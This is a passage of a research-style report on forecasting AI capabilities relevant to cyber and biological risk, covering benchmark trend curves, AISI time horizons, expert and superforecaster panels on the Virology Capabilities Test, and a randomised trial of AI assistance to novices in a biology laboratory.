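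Pimpale and colleagues also used their curves to predict when models would reach a given level. They expected a score of 1 on RE-Bench around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. According to Epoch AI's figure, a model reached that score about a year before the central date. This was within the interval, but the interval spanned almost eight years, which is too wide to be much help in deciding when to have safeguards ready.

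They again expected a score of 90% on Cybench in December 2026, with an interval from April 2026 to April 2029. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, may already have reached that level. *Section 3*, a web summary of Anthropic's cybersecurity results for its later Claude Mythos Preview model, lists a perfect score for Opus 4.6 on the 35 tasks Anthropic could run. If the model had failed all five missing tasks, it would have scored 87.5% on the full set. So it either reached 90% before the interval began or fell one task short.

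The researchers calculated their intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing 10,000 random samples from their data and refitting the curve to each one. This shows how much the answer depends on which models happened to be in the data. It can't show how likely future models are to improve for different reasons from past ones, so the intervals were probably too narrow on the early side. The paper warned that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which use much more inference compute, might invalidate its predictions. Apollo Research, where several of the team worked, published a summary, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), which adds that some of the researchers thought the estimates too conservative. Their judgement was more accurate than the fitted curve on Cybench but less accurate on SWE-bench Verified.

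### How big was the Cybench miss?

The significance of a 16-point error depends on where it falls on the curve, so the error is easier to judge in log-odds, where the method predicts a straight line. Binksmith and colleagues gave 35% as the best Cybench score in late 2024.

- At the start, a score of 35% is ln(0.35 / 0.65) = −0.62.
- The forecast of 66% is ln(0.66 / 0.34) = 0.66, a rise of 1.28.
- The result of 82% is ln(0.82 / 0.18) = 1.52, a rise of 2.14.

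The forecast change was about 60% of the actual change (1.28 / 2.14). For SWE-bench Verified, the same calculation starts from 62.2%, which Pimpale and colleagues list as the best public result with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It gives a forecast rise of 1.40 and an actual rise of 0.95, so the method overestimated the rise by about 50%.

The 60% figure depends on both the starting and ending scores. If the starting score is o1's 45%, which the organisers had missed, the forecast captured only half of the change. The ending score is also uncertain. *Section 3* gives Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, 89% on its 35-task subset. Using that as the ending score, with the original 35% start, lowers the share to 47%. Both alternatives reduce the share, so 60% is probably too high.

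The curve's level may have been wrong as well as its slope. The study forecast 66% for January 2026 and 90% for December 2026. A straight line in log-odds through those two points reaches 82% around July 2026, about six months late. The same line gives only about 24% for December 2024, well below the best score published by then. This is a rough reconstruction, because the study calculated the two forecasts in slightly different ways. But a curve that passes below the best existing score isn't surprising, since the researchers fitted it to their own simple runs as well as the leaderboard results. A forecaster can check for this before publishing by comparing the curve's value for today with today's best score.

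Some separate evidence suggests that the pace itself picked up. Anthropic tested several of its models on the same 37 Cybench tasks. Given ten attempts at each task, Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, succeeded on 35.9%, and Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 76.5% about six months later. That is a rise of 1.76 in log-odds, more than the forecast had allowed for in a whole year. This compares only two models from one company, and allowing ten attempts raises both scores, but the tasks and the number of attempts were the same.

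### Forecasting the length of a hacking task

One way to postpone the ceiling problem is to track the length of the tasks that models can do instead of the percentage they get right. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, does this with a set of self-contained hacking tasks. It measures a task's length by the time a human expert would need. Experts have been timed on just over a third of the tasks, and the other times are estimates. From a model's successes and failures, AISI calculates its "time horizon", the length of task at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

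Since a length of time has no natural maximum, AISI fits an exponential curve:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/D)

*H₀* is the time horizon at the start, *t* is the number of months since then, and *D* is the number of months the horizon takes to double. Small changes in *D* have large effects on a long forecast.

In November 2025 AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months, which the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reported to the public. By February 2026 the estimate, which covered progress since late 2024, had fallen to 4.7 months. Over two years, a time horizon of 16 minutes would grow to just over two hours if it doubled every eight months, and to more than nine hours if it doubled every 4.7 months.

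AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had both substantially exceeded even the faster trend. AISI couldn't tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a new trend. It had already tested its estimate by leaving out one model at a time, and the doubling time had stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The estimate was therefore a stable description of the models up to February, but it still failed to anticipate the next two. AISI had said that its curve was not a prediction, though a planner with no better forecast might well have used it as one.

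The starting date matters about as much as any single model. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes separate measurements by Lyptus Research, a safety research company, which give a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. For general software tasks, AISI calculates 4.2 months from METR's data since late 2024. The recent estimates agree reasonably well, despite using different tasks and, in Lyptus Research's case, a 50% success rate. A forecaster who fitted one curve to all the data since 2019 would have expected much slower progress.

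The length of the tasks in a test set limits the time horizons it can measure. The longest task in AISI's set takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed its limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI keeps that limit partly because success rates without it are too high to calculate a time horizon. The resulting time horizons are comparable between models but understate what an attacker using more tokens could do.

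AISI also found that release date is an imprecise input. After its first tests of Mythos Preview, it received a newer version of the same model. The newer version was the first model to solve a simulated network attack called "Cooling Tower", succeeding in three of ten attempts. A chart of scores by release date might show both versions at the same date.

### Learning from solved tasks

Extrapolating a benchmark's scores can't forecast further progress once the benchmark is saturated, and *Section 3* describes Cybench as saturated. But the tests still produce transcripts, the full records of what each model wrote and did, and two models may solve the same task in very different ways. One might find the flaw directly while the other stumbles on it after a dozen failed attempts.

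*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether such differences can predict how models will do on harder tasks. The researchers recreated saturation using old results. They took models from one half-year as a reference group and set aside every task that the group's three best models had all solved. They then tried to predict the ability of each model from the next half-year on the remaining, harder tasks, using only its successful transcripts on the easy ones.

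To measure ability on the harder tasks they used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. In its simplest form, the chance that a model of ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *b* is

P = σ(θ − b)

This applies the same sigmoid to individual tasks. A model that solves hard tasks gets a higher ability estimate than one that solves the same number of easy tasks.

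The best approach was pairwise judging, in which another AI model reads two transcripts of the same task and judges which shows more ability. Across 16 new models, it had an average squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that used scores alone. Scoring transcripts one at a time, or measuring features such as their length, didn't reliably beat the baseline.

The improvement sounds larger than it is. Because every model had a perfect score on the easy tasks, the baseline predicted that each new model would be as able as the average reference model. This baseline unrealistically assumes no progress over half a year of work. The study didn't compare the method with a trend line like those above, which would have been a tougher test. The gain over the baseline was statistically significant for hacking and coding but not for science and mathematics. The study didn't test biology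 separately, so the method's value for the most closely watched hazard is unknown.

Transcripts from commercial models usually lack the model's private reasoning. Hiding this reasoning in hacking transcripts raised the error from 0.20 to 0.75, and hiding the model's use of tools had a similar effect. Pairwise judging with the reasoning hidden still beat the baseline on all six commercial models tested, but the test covered only coding.

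The worst failure came in early 2025, when the first group of reasoning models arrived. In mathematics, the average squared error was 0.24 for three ordinary models and 6.20 for five reasoning models. The judges had underestimated the reasoning models' ability by 2.1 to 3.0 units. Under the simple formula above, if the judges' estimate implied that such a model had a 50% chance of solving a task, its true chance was between 89% and 95%. Hiding the reasoning text removed only about half of the error. The arrival of reasoning models is the same change in how models work that Pimpale and colleagues had worried about, and reading transcripts doesn't seem to protect a forecaster from it.

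The method also works only on models that already exist. A developer could use it to learn within days that a model with an unremarkable perfect score deserves harder testing, but not to predict what next year's model will do.

### From benchmark scores to uplift

All these methods predict how a model will do on a test. Uplift is closer to the actual danger, but a trial to measure it can take months. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose estimating it from benchmark scores instead. They define uplift as a ratio:

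U = performance of people with the model / performance of people without it

A ratio of 1 means that the model makes no difference. They would then fit a regression to past trials:

U ≈ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

Each *BM* is a model's score on one benchmark, and each *β* measures how much uplift changes when that score changes. The benchmarks might be graduate-level exams and tests of following instructions for biology, and tests of coding and of writing attacks for hacking. A developer could use the formula to estimate a new model's uplift from its scores, and save the expensive trials for spot checks and for models whose estimated uplift exceeds a set limit.

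Vaccaro and colleagues have so far only proposed the formula, not fitted it, and their review of the evidence shows how hard fitting it would be. They list nine evaluations with human participants, of which five include enough data to calculate a ratio. The other four give only a finding of no significant difference. The five evaluations yield nine ratios, from 0.94 to 2.5, for different tasks and kinds of participants. With three or four benchmarks in the formula, there would be very little data left to test it on.

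The ratios also vary for the same model. Three Anthropic documents report ratios of 2.1, 1.5 and 1.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The third came from a different task, but the first two both came from drafting plans. Benchmark scores can't explain the difference between those two, because they would be the same each time. It must come from the participants, the marking or chance, and most of these evaluations don't have a public participant count.

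Even with more data, the ratio would be hard to use in the formula. If nobody in the comparison group can do the task, the ratio is infinite, and a regression can't use it. Vaccaro and colleagues sensibly treat that case as a special warning sign, but this removes the most worrying results from the data. A percentage score also can't exceed 100%, so the largest possible ratio is one divided by the comparison group's score. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that should cause concern. No model can reach that ratio if people without the model score more than 20%.

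## Asking experts and forecasters to predict test scores

Curve-fitting needs past scores, and many tests of hazardous ability have hardly any, because the test is new or its owners may have tried it on only two or three models. Organisers can instead ask a panel of experts or forecasters, who can consider information that past scores leave out, such as how hard the laboratory work is or what companies are likely to train next. In 2025 one panel's median forecast of a mathematics score was off by less than one percentage point. Most members of another panel, asked about the timing of a result on a practical virology test, were off by more than five years.

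### How a panel makes a forecast

The organisers first decide whom to ask. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments and expert panels, assembled a panel that included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories, members of the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, people who had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think-tank researchers. It also invited superforecasters who had done well at predicting geopolitical events.

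The AI 2025 survey drew a very different group, because AI Digest recruited mainly through its posts on X and its monthly newsletter. According to Epoch AI, 73% of respondents said they had professional or academic experience in AI, though most of them had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Epoch AI suspects respondents were more optimistic about near-term AI progress than almost anyone else.

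Panellists then usually read background material, such as a description of the test, the best scores so far and a measure of human performance. For Cybench, Binksmith and colleagues told respondents that the fastest professional teams had taken from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours to solve a task. Sharing material gives panellists the same starting point, but it also means that any mistake in the material affects all of them.

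Panellists answer with a probability, a date or a set of quantiles, depending on the question. Some organisers then have them exchange reasons. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, in which about half of the participants were superforecasters and half were experts on particular threats. Participants first discussed their forecasts within their own group and could revise them. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the merged groups debated the questions again before each member submitted another individual forecast. In such discussions, an expert can explain why a laboratory step is difficult and a generalist can ask how often experts have been wrong about similar steps, but a persuasive speaker can also spread a mistake to the whole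 group.

Finally, the organisers combine the answers, usually by taking the median. If five people predict scores of 40%, 50%, 60%, 65% and 95%, the median is 60%, and it would still be 60% if the highest prediction were 70%. AI Futures Project describes the combined forecast in the AI 2025 survey as the median of the respondents' medians.

Combining forecasts helps because some individual errors cancel out. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that taking the median in the 2022 tournament improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual performance. Errors that people share don't cancel, however. Suppose that each person's error has variance *s*², that the errors average zero over many questions, and that any two people's errors have a correlation of *r*. The expected squared error of the average of *n* forecasts is then

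s² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

With a correlation of 0.5, the expected squared error is 0.55*s*² for ten people and 0.501*s*² for 345, the number who answered the survey's Cybench question. The extra 335 people reduce the error by only about 9%. The formula is for the mean, but the median has the same weakness. A large panel therefore does little to reduce the error if its members have read the same misleading background material or made the same assumption about the next generation of models.

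Adding weaker forecasters can make a team's forecast worse. Metaculus runs a contest between professional forecasters and AI forecasting programs. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reported that a team of the ten best programs scored 0.26 points per question less than ten professionals, which was not a statistically significant difference. A team of all 274 programs trailed the professionals by 12.08 points.

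### The Virology Capabilities Test

The most important panel forecast of a dangerous-capability evaluation concerned the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), whose makers include the pandemic-prevention organisation SecureBio. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that exam-style questions miss much of what makes someone useful in a laboratory. Researchers often have to interpret an ambiguous result and decide what to do next, using knowledge they picked up from colleagues rather than textbooks. Each VCT question therefore describes an experimental problem, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what the researcher should do.

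The questions came from 68 virologists with an average of almost six years of research experience. They submitted more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it, and SecureBio removed questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web. It also left out a small amount of virology material that it considered too hazardous. Of the remaining 322 questions, 221 included an image and 101 were text only.

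Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions that SecureBio matched to their stated areas of expertise. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and outscored 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%, and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6%. The first model to beat the median virologist was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had released in February 2024, so AI had passed this mark long before SecureBio discovered it.

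Experts did badly even on questions about their own specialities. SecureBio's explanation is that each answer key represents what a few virologists agreed on, and individual virologists often failed to identify that consensus. The models were better at it, perhaps because they had learned from the writings of many experts. Models also consistently disagreed with the key on a few questions, which SecureBio took as a reason to think about how to measure progress once experts are no longer a reliable standard. A very high score may therefore be harder to interpret than a moderate one.

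VCT has been useful partly because models did not quickly reach top scores on it. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that most publicly described multiple-choice tests of biological risk had rapidly become saturated, but VCT had not. Its scores were still rising fast, however. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025. The best score on VCT's text-only questions more than quadrupled over that period, and o3 scored about twice as high as the expert virologists.

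Anyone forecasting a VCT score now has to specify which questions the score covers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a full test of 279 questions, of which 172 need images. The other 107 are text-only, slightly more than in the original version even though the full test is smaller. The report gives the experts' score on the text-only questions as 21.1%. Human scores hardly differ between the two versions, but a model's score on the 107 text-only questions may be quite different from its score on all 279.

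### Predicting when AI would match the best virologists

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters about VCT before most of these results were known. According to TIME, the survey took place between December 2024 and February 2025. The institute published its findings in July 2025. Of the experts, 59% said they had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 24% in biosecurity only and 17% in laboratory biology only. More than three-quarters had a doctorate.

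The institute asked how 13 possible AI capabilities would affect the risk of a human-caused epidemic. One was AI matching the best of five teams of virologists on VCT, which raised the median expert's estimate of the annual risk from 0.3% to 1.5%. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030.

Working with SecureBio, the institute then found that o3 had matched the best team in April 2025, about two months after the survey closed. It thought models had probably also reached another of the 13 capabilities, strong performance on long-form questions about creating biological threats. Experts and superforecasters had both expected such capabilities to take until about 2030, so the superforecasters' experience did not prevent this error.

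The forecast was harder than it looks because participants had to predict both the best model's score and the best human team's. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports in its abstract that the researchers ran the human comparison only after seeing how much importance experts attached to it. Even SecureBio, which had more information than most, was surprised by how poorly individual virologists did.

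The individual average of 22.1% would not have been enough to predict a team's score, which also depends on how the members work together. Suppose a team has three members, each with an independent 22% chance of knowing the answer. The team will score about 53% if a member who knows the answer always convinces the others, but only 22% if the team always defers to its most senior member. The comparison also used the best of five teams, which scored higher than a typical team.

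Many participants probably underestimated the models as well as overestimating the virologists. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 33.6% in October 2024 and o3's 43.8% in April 2025, the score rose by 0.43 in log-odds. At that pace, the best model would reach 80% in early 2027. Even a participant who thought the best team would score 80% would therefore have answered "after 2030" only if they expected slower progress. This is a rough calculation from two models by different companies, and o3's score was not available during the survey.

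Biologists may have had little experience of what the models could do. SecureBio asked some of the virologists who took part in VCT whether a model that matched them on such problems would make them more productive. Almost all expected large gains, but none used a language model at work. These virologists weren't the institute's panel, so their answers are only suggestive of the panel's experience. OpenAI had announced o3 in December 2024, around the time the institute's survey began. Some survey participants therefore predicted that it would take more than five years to reach a result that an already announced model would soon achieve.

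The institute's chart shows forecasts of when AI would *outperform* the best team, but the institute found that o3 can *match* it. If o3 had only tied, a strict judge might have waited for the next model. That would have made little difference here, because the error was more than five years, but the wording could have caused a dispute in a closer case.

### The AI 2025 survey

AI 2025's respondents had an easier task in some respects, because they were forecasting only about a year ahead and their background material included a recent score for every benchmark. The table compares their median forecasts with the final scores given by Epoch AI and shows how many of the respondents' 80% intervals contained the score.

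| Benchmark | Median forecast | Score at the end of 2025 | Forecast minus score | 80% intervals that contained the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 1.13 | −0.03 | 86.6% of 149 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | +7.1 points | 87.0% of 146 |
| Cybench | 62% | 82% | −20 points | 70.0% of 130 |
| OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% | −12.6 points | 85.8% of 127 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | −0.7 points | 76.5% of 132 |

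The panel's errors were very similar to those of the curve that Pimpale and colleagues fitted. On SWE-bench Verified, the panel predicted 88%, one point above the curve's high-elicitation forecast, and both were too high. On Cybench, the panel predicted 62%, four points below the curve's forecast, and both were much too low. Measured in log-odds from Cybench's 35% baseline, the panel predicted about half of the actual rise, compared with about 60% for the curve. Asking several hundred people was therefore no more accurate than using the curve on these two tests, although the panel did very well on RE-Bench.

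Epoch AI looked for explanations of the Cybench error in the written reasons of a few dozen respondents. Some hadn't extrapolated from earlier scores. They said the tasks seemed very hard but didn't make clear how they turned that into a number. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test, but Anthropic published the top score. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who took part in the survey, notes in a post for Planned Obsolescence that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39 tasks Anthropic ran. Its score would have been 80% even if it had failed the one task Anthropic didn't run.

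The mistaken baseline may also have contributed to the error. Someone who expected a gain of 27 points would have predicted 62% when starting from the 35% in the survey's materials, and 72% when starting from o1's 45%. Using o1's score would have halved that person's error, but nobody knows how many respondents reasoned this way.

Respondents were optimistic about SWE-bench Verified for reasons that Epoch AI still considers broadly right: programming tasks suit reasoning models, companies train specifically to do well on this benchmark, and scores often rise quickly once they pass the middle of the range. Many respondents therefore predicted scores near 90%. A few gave lower forecasts because they started from the older baseline of 55%, but the median forecast was still too high. Epoch AI finds it slightly puzzling that the final score wasn't closer to 90% and thinks this might be chance.

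The nearly perfect median forecast for FrontierMath combines two groups. People who answered before the o3 announcement had a median about 30 points too low, and those who answered later had a median about 10 points too high. The later group seems to have reacted slightly too strongly to o3's score, as did Epoch AI's own analyst, who wrote in May 2025 that he expected a score clearly above 50% by the end of the year and considered even 75% reasonable.

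Across the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of the forecasters' 80% intervals contained the final score, a better result than on Cybench alone. But the intervals were too wide on three benchmarks and too narrow, or in the wrong place, on Cybench and FrontierMath. Fewer than 40% of respondents to each question gave a valid interval, and they may have been the more careful forecasters. The OSWorld figure might also predate Epoch AI's correction of the final score.

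Respondents' accuracy had little to do with their broader expectations about AI. Those who expected human-level AI after 2030 did slightly better on the five benchmarks than those who expected it sooner, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. AI Futures Project reports that its staff, who expected rapid progress, did particularly well on Cybench, where the panel as a whole had predicted too little progress. Two of them did worst on RE-Bench and another did worst on SWE-bench Verified, in each case because they had predicted too much progress.

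### The tournament of 2022

The earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022, covers a longer period, although its AI questions were about general rather than dangerous capabilities. It asked 169 superforecasters and domain experts to forecast threats such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute assessed the results, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes.

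Three of the AI questions were about benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). A fourth was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group assigned to what happened.

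| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

No single row is strong evidence against the experts' forecasts, since an outcome with a probability of 25% should happen a quarter of the time. The four rows together are stronger evidence. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 500 using the experts' probabilities and about 1 in 32,000 using the superforecasters'. But the outcomes weren't independent, because better language models raise scores on all these tests. A single mistake about the general pace of progress could explain the low probabilities across the whole table.

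The participants overestimated progress in climate technology, sometimes by a wide margin, so they weren't simply cautious about new technology. Superforecasters' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

Experts did better than superforecasters on the tournament's AI questions, but the two groups had nearly identical accuracy across all 38 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that superforecasters predicted the results of a later laboratory trial more accurately than specialists in biosecurity or virology did. Since neither group was consistently more accurate, organisers have good reason to recruit both.

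Two simple methods, assuming no change and continuing the existing trend, also did at least as well as most individuals. The median forecast may have been slightly better than the no-change method, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend method. The institute attributes the two methods' success partly to the mix of questions, many of which involved rare events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly. The no-change method would have been terrible for forecasting AI scores.

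### Do forecasters always underestimate AI?

Cotra calls it conventional wisdom that people underestimate progress on benchmarks and overestimate how useful AI is in practice. The 2022 tournament and the virology forecasts fit the claim about benchmarks. The AI 2025 survey fits it less well, since two of its five medians were almost exact and one was too high. Cotra's own forecasts were too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, whose score she had forecast about a week before OpenAI announced o3. She still finished third among the survey's respondents. She also badly underestimated AI companies' revenue, contrary to the usual pattern.

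The unfavourable cases may also give a skewed picture, because the virology and olympiad questions both asked *when* something would happen. If AI reaches a milestone early, everyone soon learns that the later forecasts were wrong. But if someone in early 2025 predicted a milestone for 2026 and AI doesn't reach it until 2035, nobody will know the size of the error until then. Until enough time has passed, the largest known errors on such questions will tend to be underestimates of AI, even if overestimates are just as common.

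Questions about a score on a fixed date don't have this problem, because they can be settled whether progress is fast or slow. On those questions, the overestimates so far have been fairly small, at 7 points for the survey's median on SWE-bench Verified and about 10 for the later FrontierMath group. The underestimates include 20 points on Cybench, 30 for the earlier FrontierMath group, and those on the three benchmarks from 2022. This is some evidence that forecasters tend to underestimate AI, but it falls well short of justifying raising every forecast by a fixed amount. Adding 20 points to all the survey's percentage forecasts would have corrected the one for Cybench, but it would also have made the FrontierMath forecast much worse and raised the SWE-bench Verified forecast to an impossible 108%.

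The reason the AI 2025 panel did better than the other two is less clear. Its members followed AI closely, but they also had a shorter period to forecast and a recent score for each benchmark. The virology panel also had to guess the human score, and the 2022 participants were forecasting up to three years ahead. To find out how much expertise matters, an organiser would need to ask different kinds of people the same questions at the same time. Repeating the questions would also help, and the Forecasting Research Institute has planned a panel that will track experts' predictions of AI progress over time.

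AI Digest and AI Futures Project ran a new survey for 2026, which closed on 25 January and added questions about uplift. Cotra published her own forecasts for the year, several of which rely heavily on existing trends. For example, Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines 37 benchmarks into one number, stood at 154 and was rising by 15.5 points a year, so she predicted 169. She calculated that this would correspond to about 85% on the original FrontierMath problems, but thought the actual score might be nearer 80% because progress slows as a benchmark approaches saturation.

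Cotra also predicted METR's time horizon for software tasks, at a 50% success rate. The longest reported figure was 4 hours 49 minutes, and her median for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, which implies a doubling about every five months. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours, and her 80th was a true value of about 40 hours, which she thought METR would be unable to measure accurately. METR would need longer tasks even to measure 24 hours. Unless it had them in time, it might never be possible to tell whether a forecast of 24 hours or one of 40 was closer.

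## Predicting the result of a trial with human participants

People who underestimate AI on written tests may overestimate how much it helps people do practical work. The virology panel did not expect AI to match the best expert team on the Virology Capabilities Test until after 2030, but a model did so within months. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people how much AI models would help beginners in a laboratory, however, the median forecasts implied that the models would more than double the success rate. In the trial, the beginners with models did slightly worse than those without.

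### Why a trial is harder to forecast than a score

An uplift trial produces two success rates, one for people with models and one for people with only the internet, and researchers compare them using the difference or the ratio. A forecaster who knows exactly how good the models are could still be far off on either if she misjudges what a beginner can learn from videos and search engines.

Chance also matters much more than it does on a benchmark. In a group of 77 people, each extra success raises the rate by 1.3 percentage points. If the true success rate is 7%, the group would have between three and eight successes about 82% of the time, so the published figure could easily be 4% or 10%.

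The result also depends on how well participants do the work. A model can explain a laboratory technique, but the participant has to carry it out, notice when something looks wrong, describe the problem and recognise bad advice. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, wrote in a post for METR (2026) that such studies measure a model's ability combined with people's skill at using it. Forecasting questions about benchmarks usually concern the best model under the best conditions, whereas a trial's result is an average over everyone who enrolled, including those who lose interest.

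### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial between June and August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes it as the largest public trial of its kind. Earlier hands-on studies had ten participants or fewer, or covered only short tasks.

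The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks' experience with the relevant laboratory techniques. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to work with models and the internet, and 76 to work with the internet alone. The first group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block hazardous requests. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no other instructions. The scientists who assessed their samples didn't know which group had produced them.

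The five tasks used low-risk materials and represented steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. Three were "core" tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The main measure, announced in advance, was the share of people who completed all three. Four people with access to models did so (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). The difference was far from statistically significant.

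To decide how many participants they needed, the researchers had estimated success rates beforehand. The table compares these planning estimates with the results, including the rates for single tasks from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Core task | Planned for, internet only | Planned for, with models | Result, internet only | Result, with models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
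| Growing cells | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The planners predicted almost exactly how many beginners could grow cells unaided, but greatly overestimated how many could complete the other two tasks. They expected models to help most with assembling DNA, but that was the only one of the five tasks on which the group with models had a lower success rate than the group without them.

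The last row is also hard to predict from the rows above it. If success on each task were independent of success on the others, the internet group's three rates would multiply to about 1.2%, or one person, but five people completed all three. Capable or persistent people probably did well on everything, and nobody could start on the virus before succeeding with the cells. A forecaster has to estimate both how hard each task is and how strongly success on one correlates with success on the others.

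Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the true effect was positive. They chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than the measure they had announced beforehand. The estimate of 1.42 is also for a single task. For completing all three core tasks, the estimated ratio was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

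The model group also made more partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the model group reached every step except the last step in assembling DNA. Participants with models succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier on average. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with models succeeded at that task, compared with 62.5% of those without, a significant difference. However, this was one of several comparisons, and it excludes everyone who gave up.

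### What the forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts before the results were known. The table shows their median forecasts for completing all three core tasks. The last two columns are calculated from those medians, so they may not match what any individual forecaster expected.

| | Internet only | With models | Difference | Ratio |
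|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 points | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 points | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 points | 1.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians were between those of the other two groups.

Virologists and superforecasters seem to have made different mistakes. Virologists overestimated the success rate of the model group by 35 points and that of the internet-only group by 23, so about two-thirds of their error came from overestimating how well participants would do without a model. They may have forgotten how hard routine laboratory work is for someone who has never done it. Superforecasters overestimated the internet-only group by only about 1 point and the model group by 11, so nearly all of their error came from overestimating how much AI would help.

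Superforecasters were closest on the two success rates and the difference between them. Virologists had the worst forecasts of the rates but were closest on their ratio, which is how Vaccaro and colleagues define uplift.

The evidence that the groups differ in skill is weak. The institute reported a p-value for each difference, which is the probability of a gap at least that large if the groups had the same underlying views. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

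| Comparison | p-value, internet only | p-value, with models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists against everyone else | 0.179 | 0.065 |
| Superforecasters against both groups of experts | 0.727 | 0.239 |

None of the four comparisons reaches that level. The institute also drew many random samples from its own forecasters. In more than 75% of them, superforecasters had the lowest median, followed by biosecurity experts and then virologists. The institute therefore considers the order robust, but that may be too strong, since the order could have been different in nearly a quarter of the samples.

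The 12 survey questions with known answers provide stronger evidence. The institute scored everyone's forecasts on them and identified the 15 best forecasters. Ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none were virologists. If the 15 had been chosen at random, the chance of including no virologists would have been about 1.5%. However, the institute says its cut-off was arbitrary, and one surprising trial could have affected many of the answers. On a trial where nearly everyone guessed too high, any group that tends to give low numbers will look skilful.

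### How large an effect the trial could have noticed

A finding of no significant difference is informative only if the trial would probably have detected a difference that mattered. Five of the 76 people without models succeeded. How many of the 77 with models would have had to succeed for the difference to be significant?

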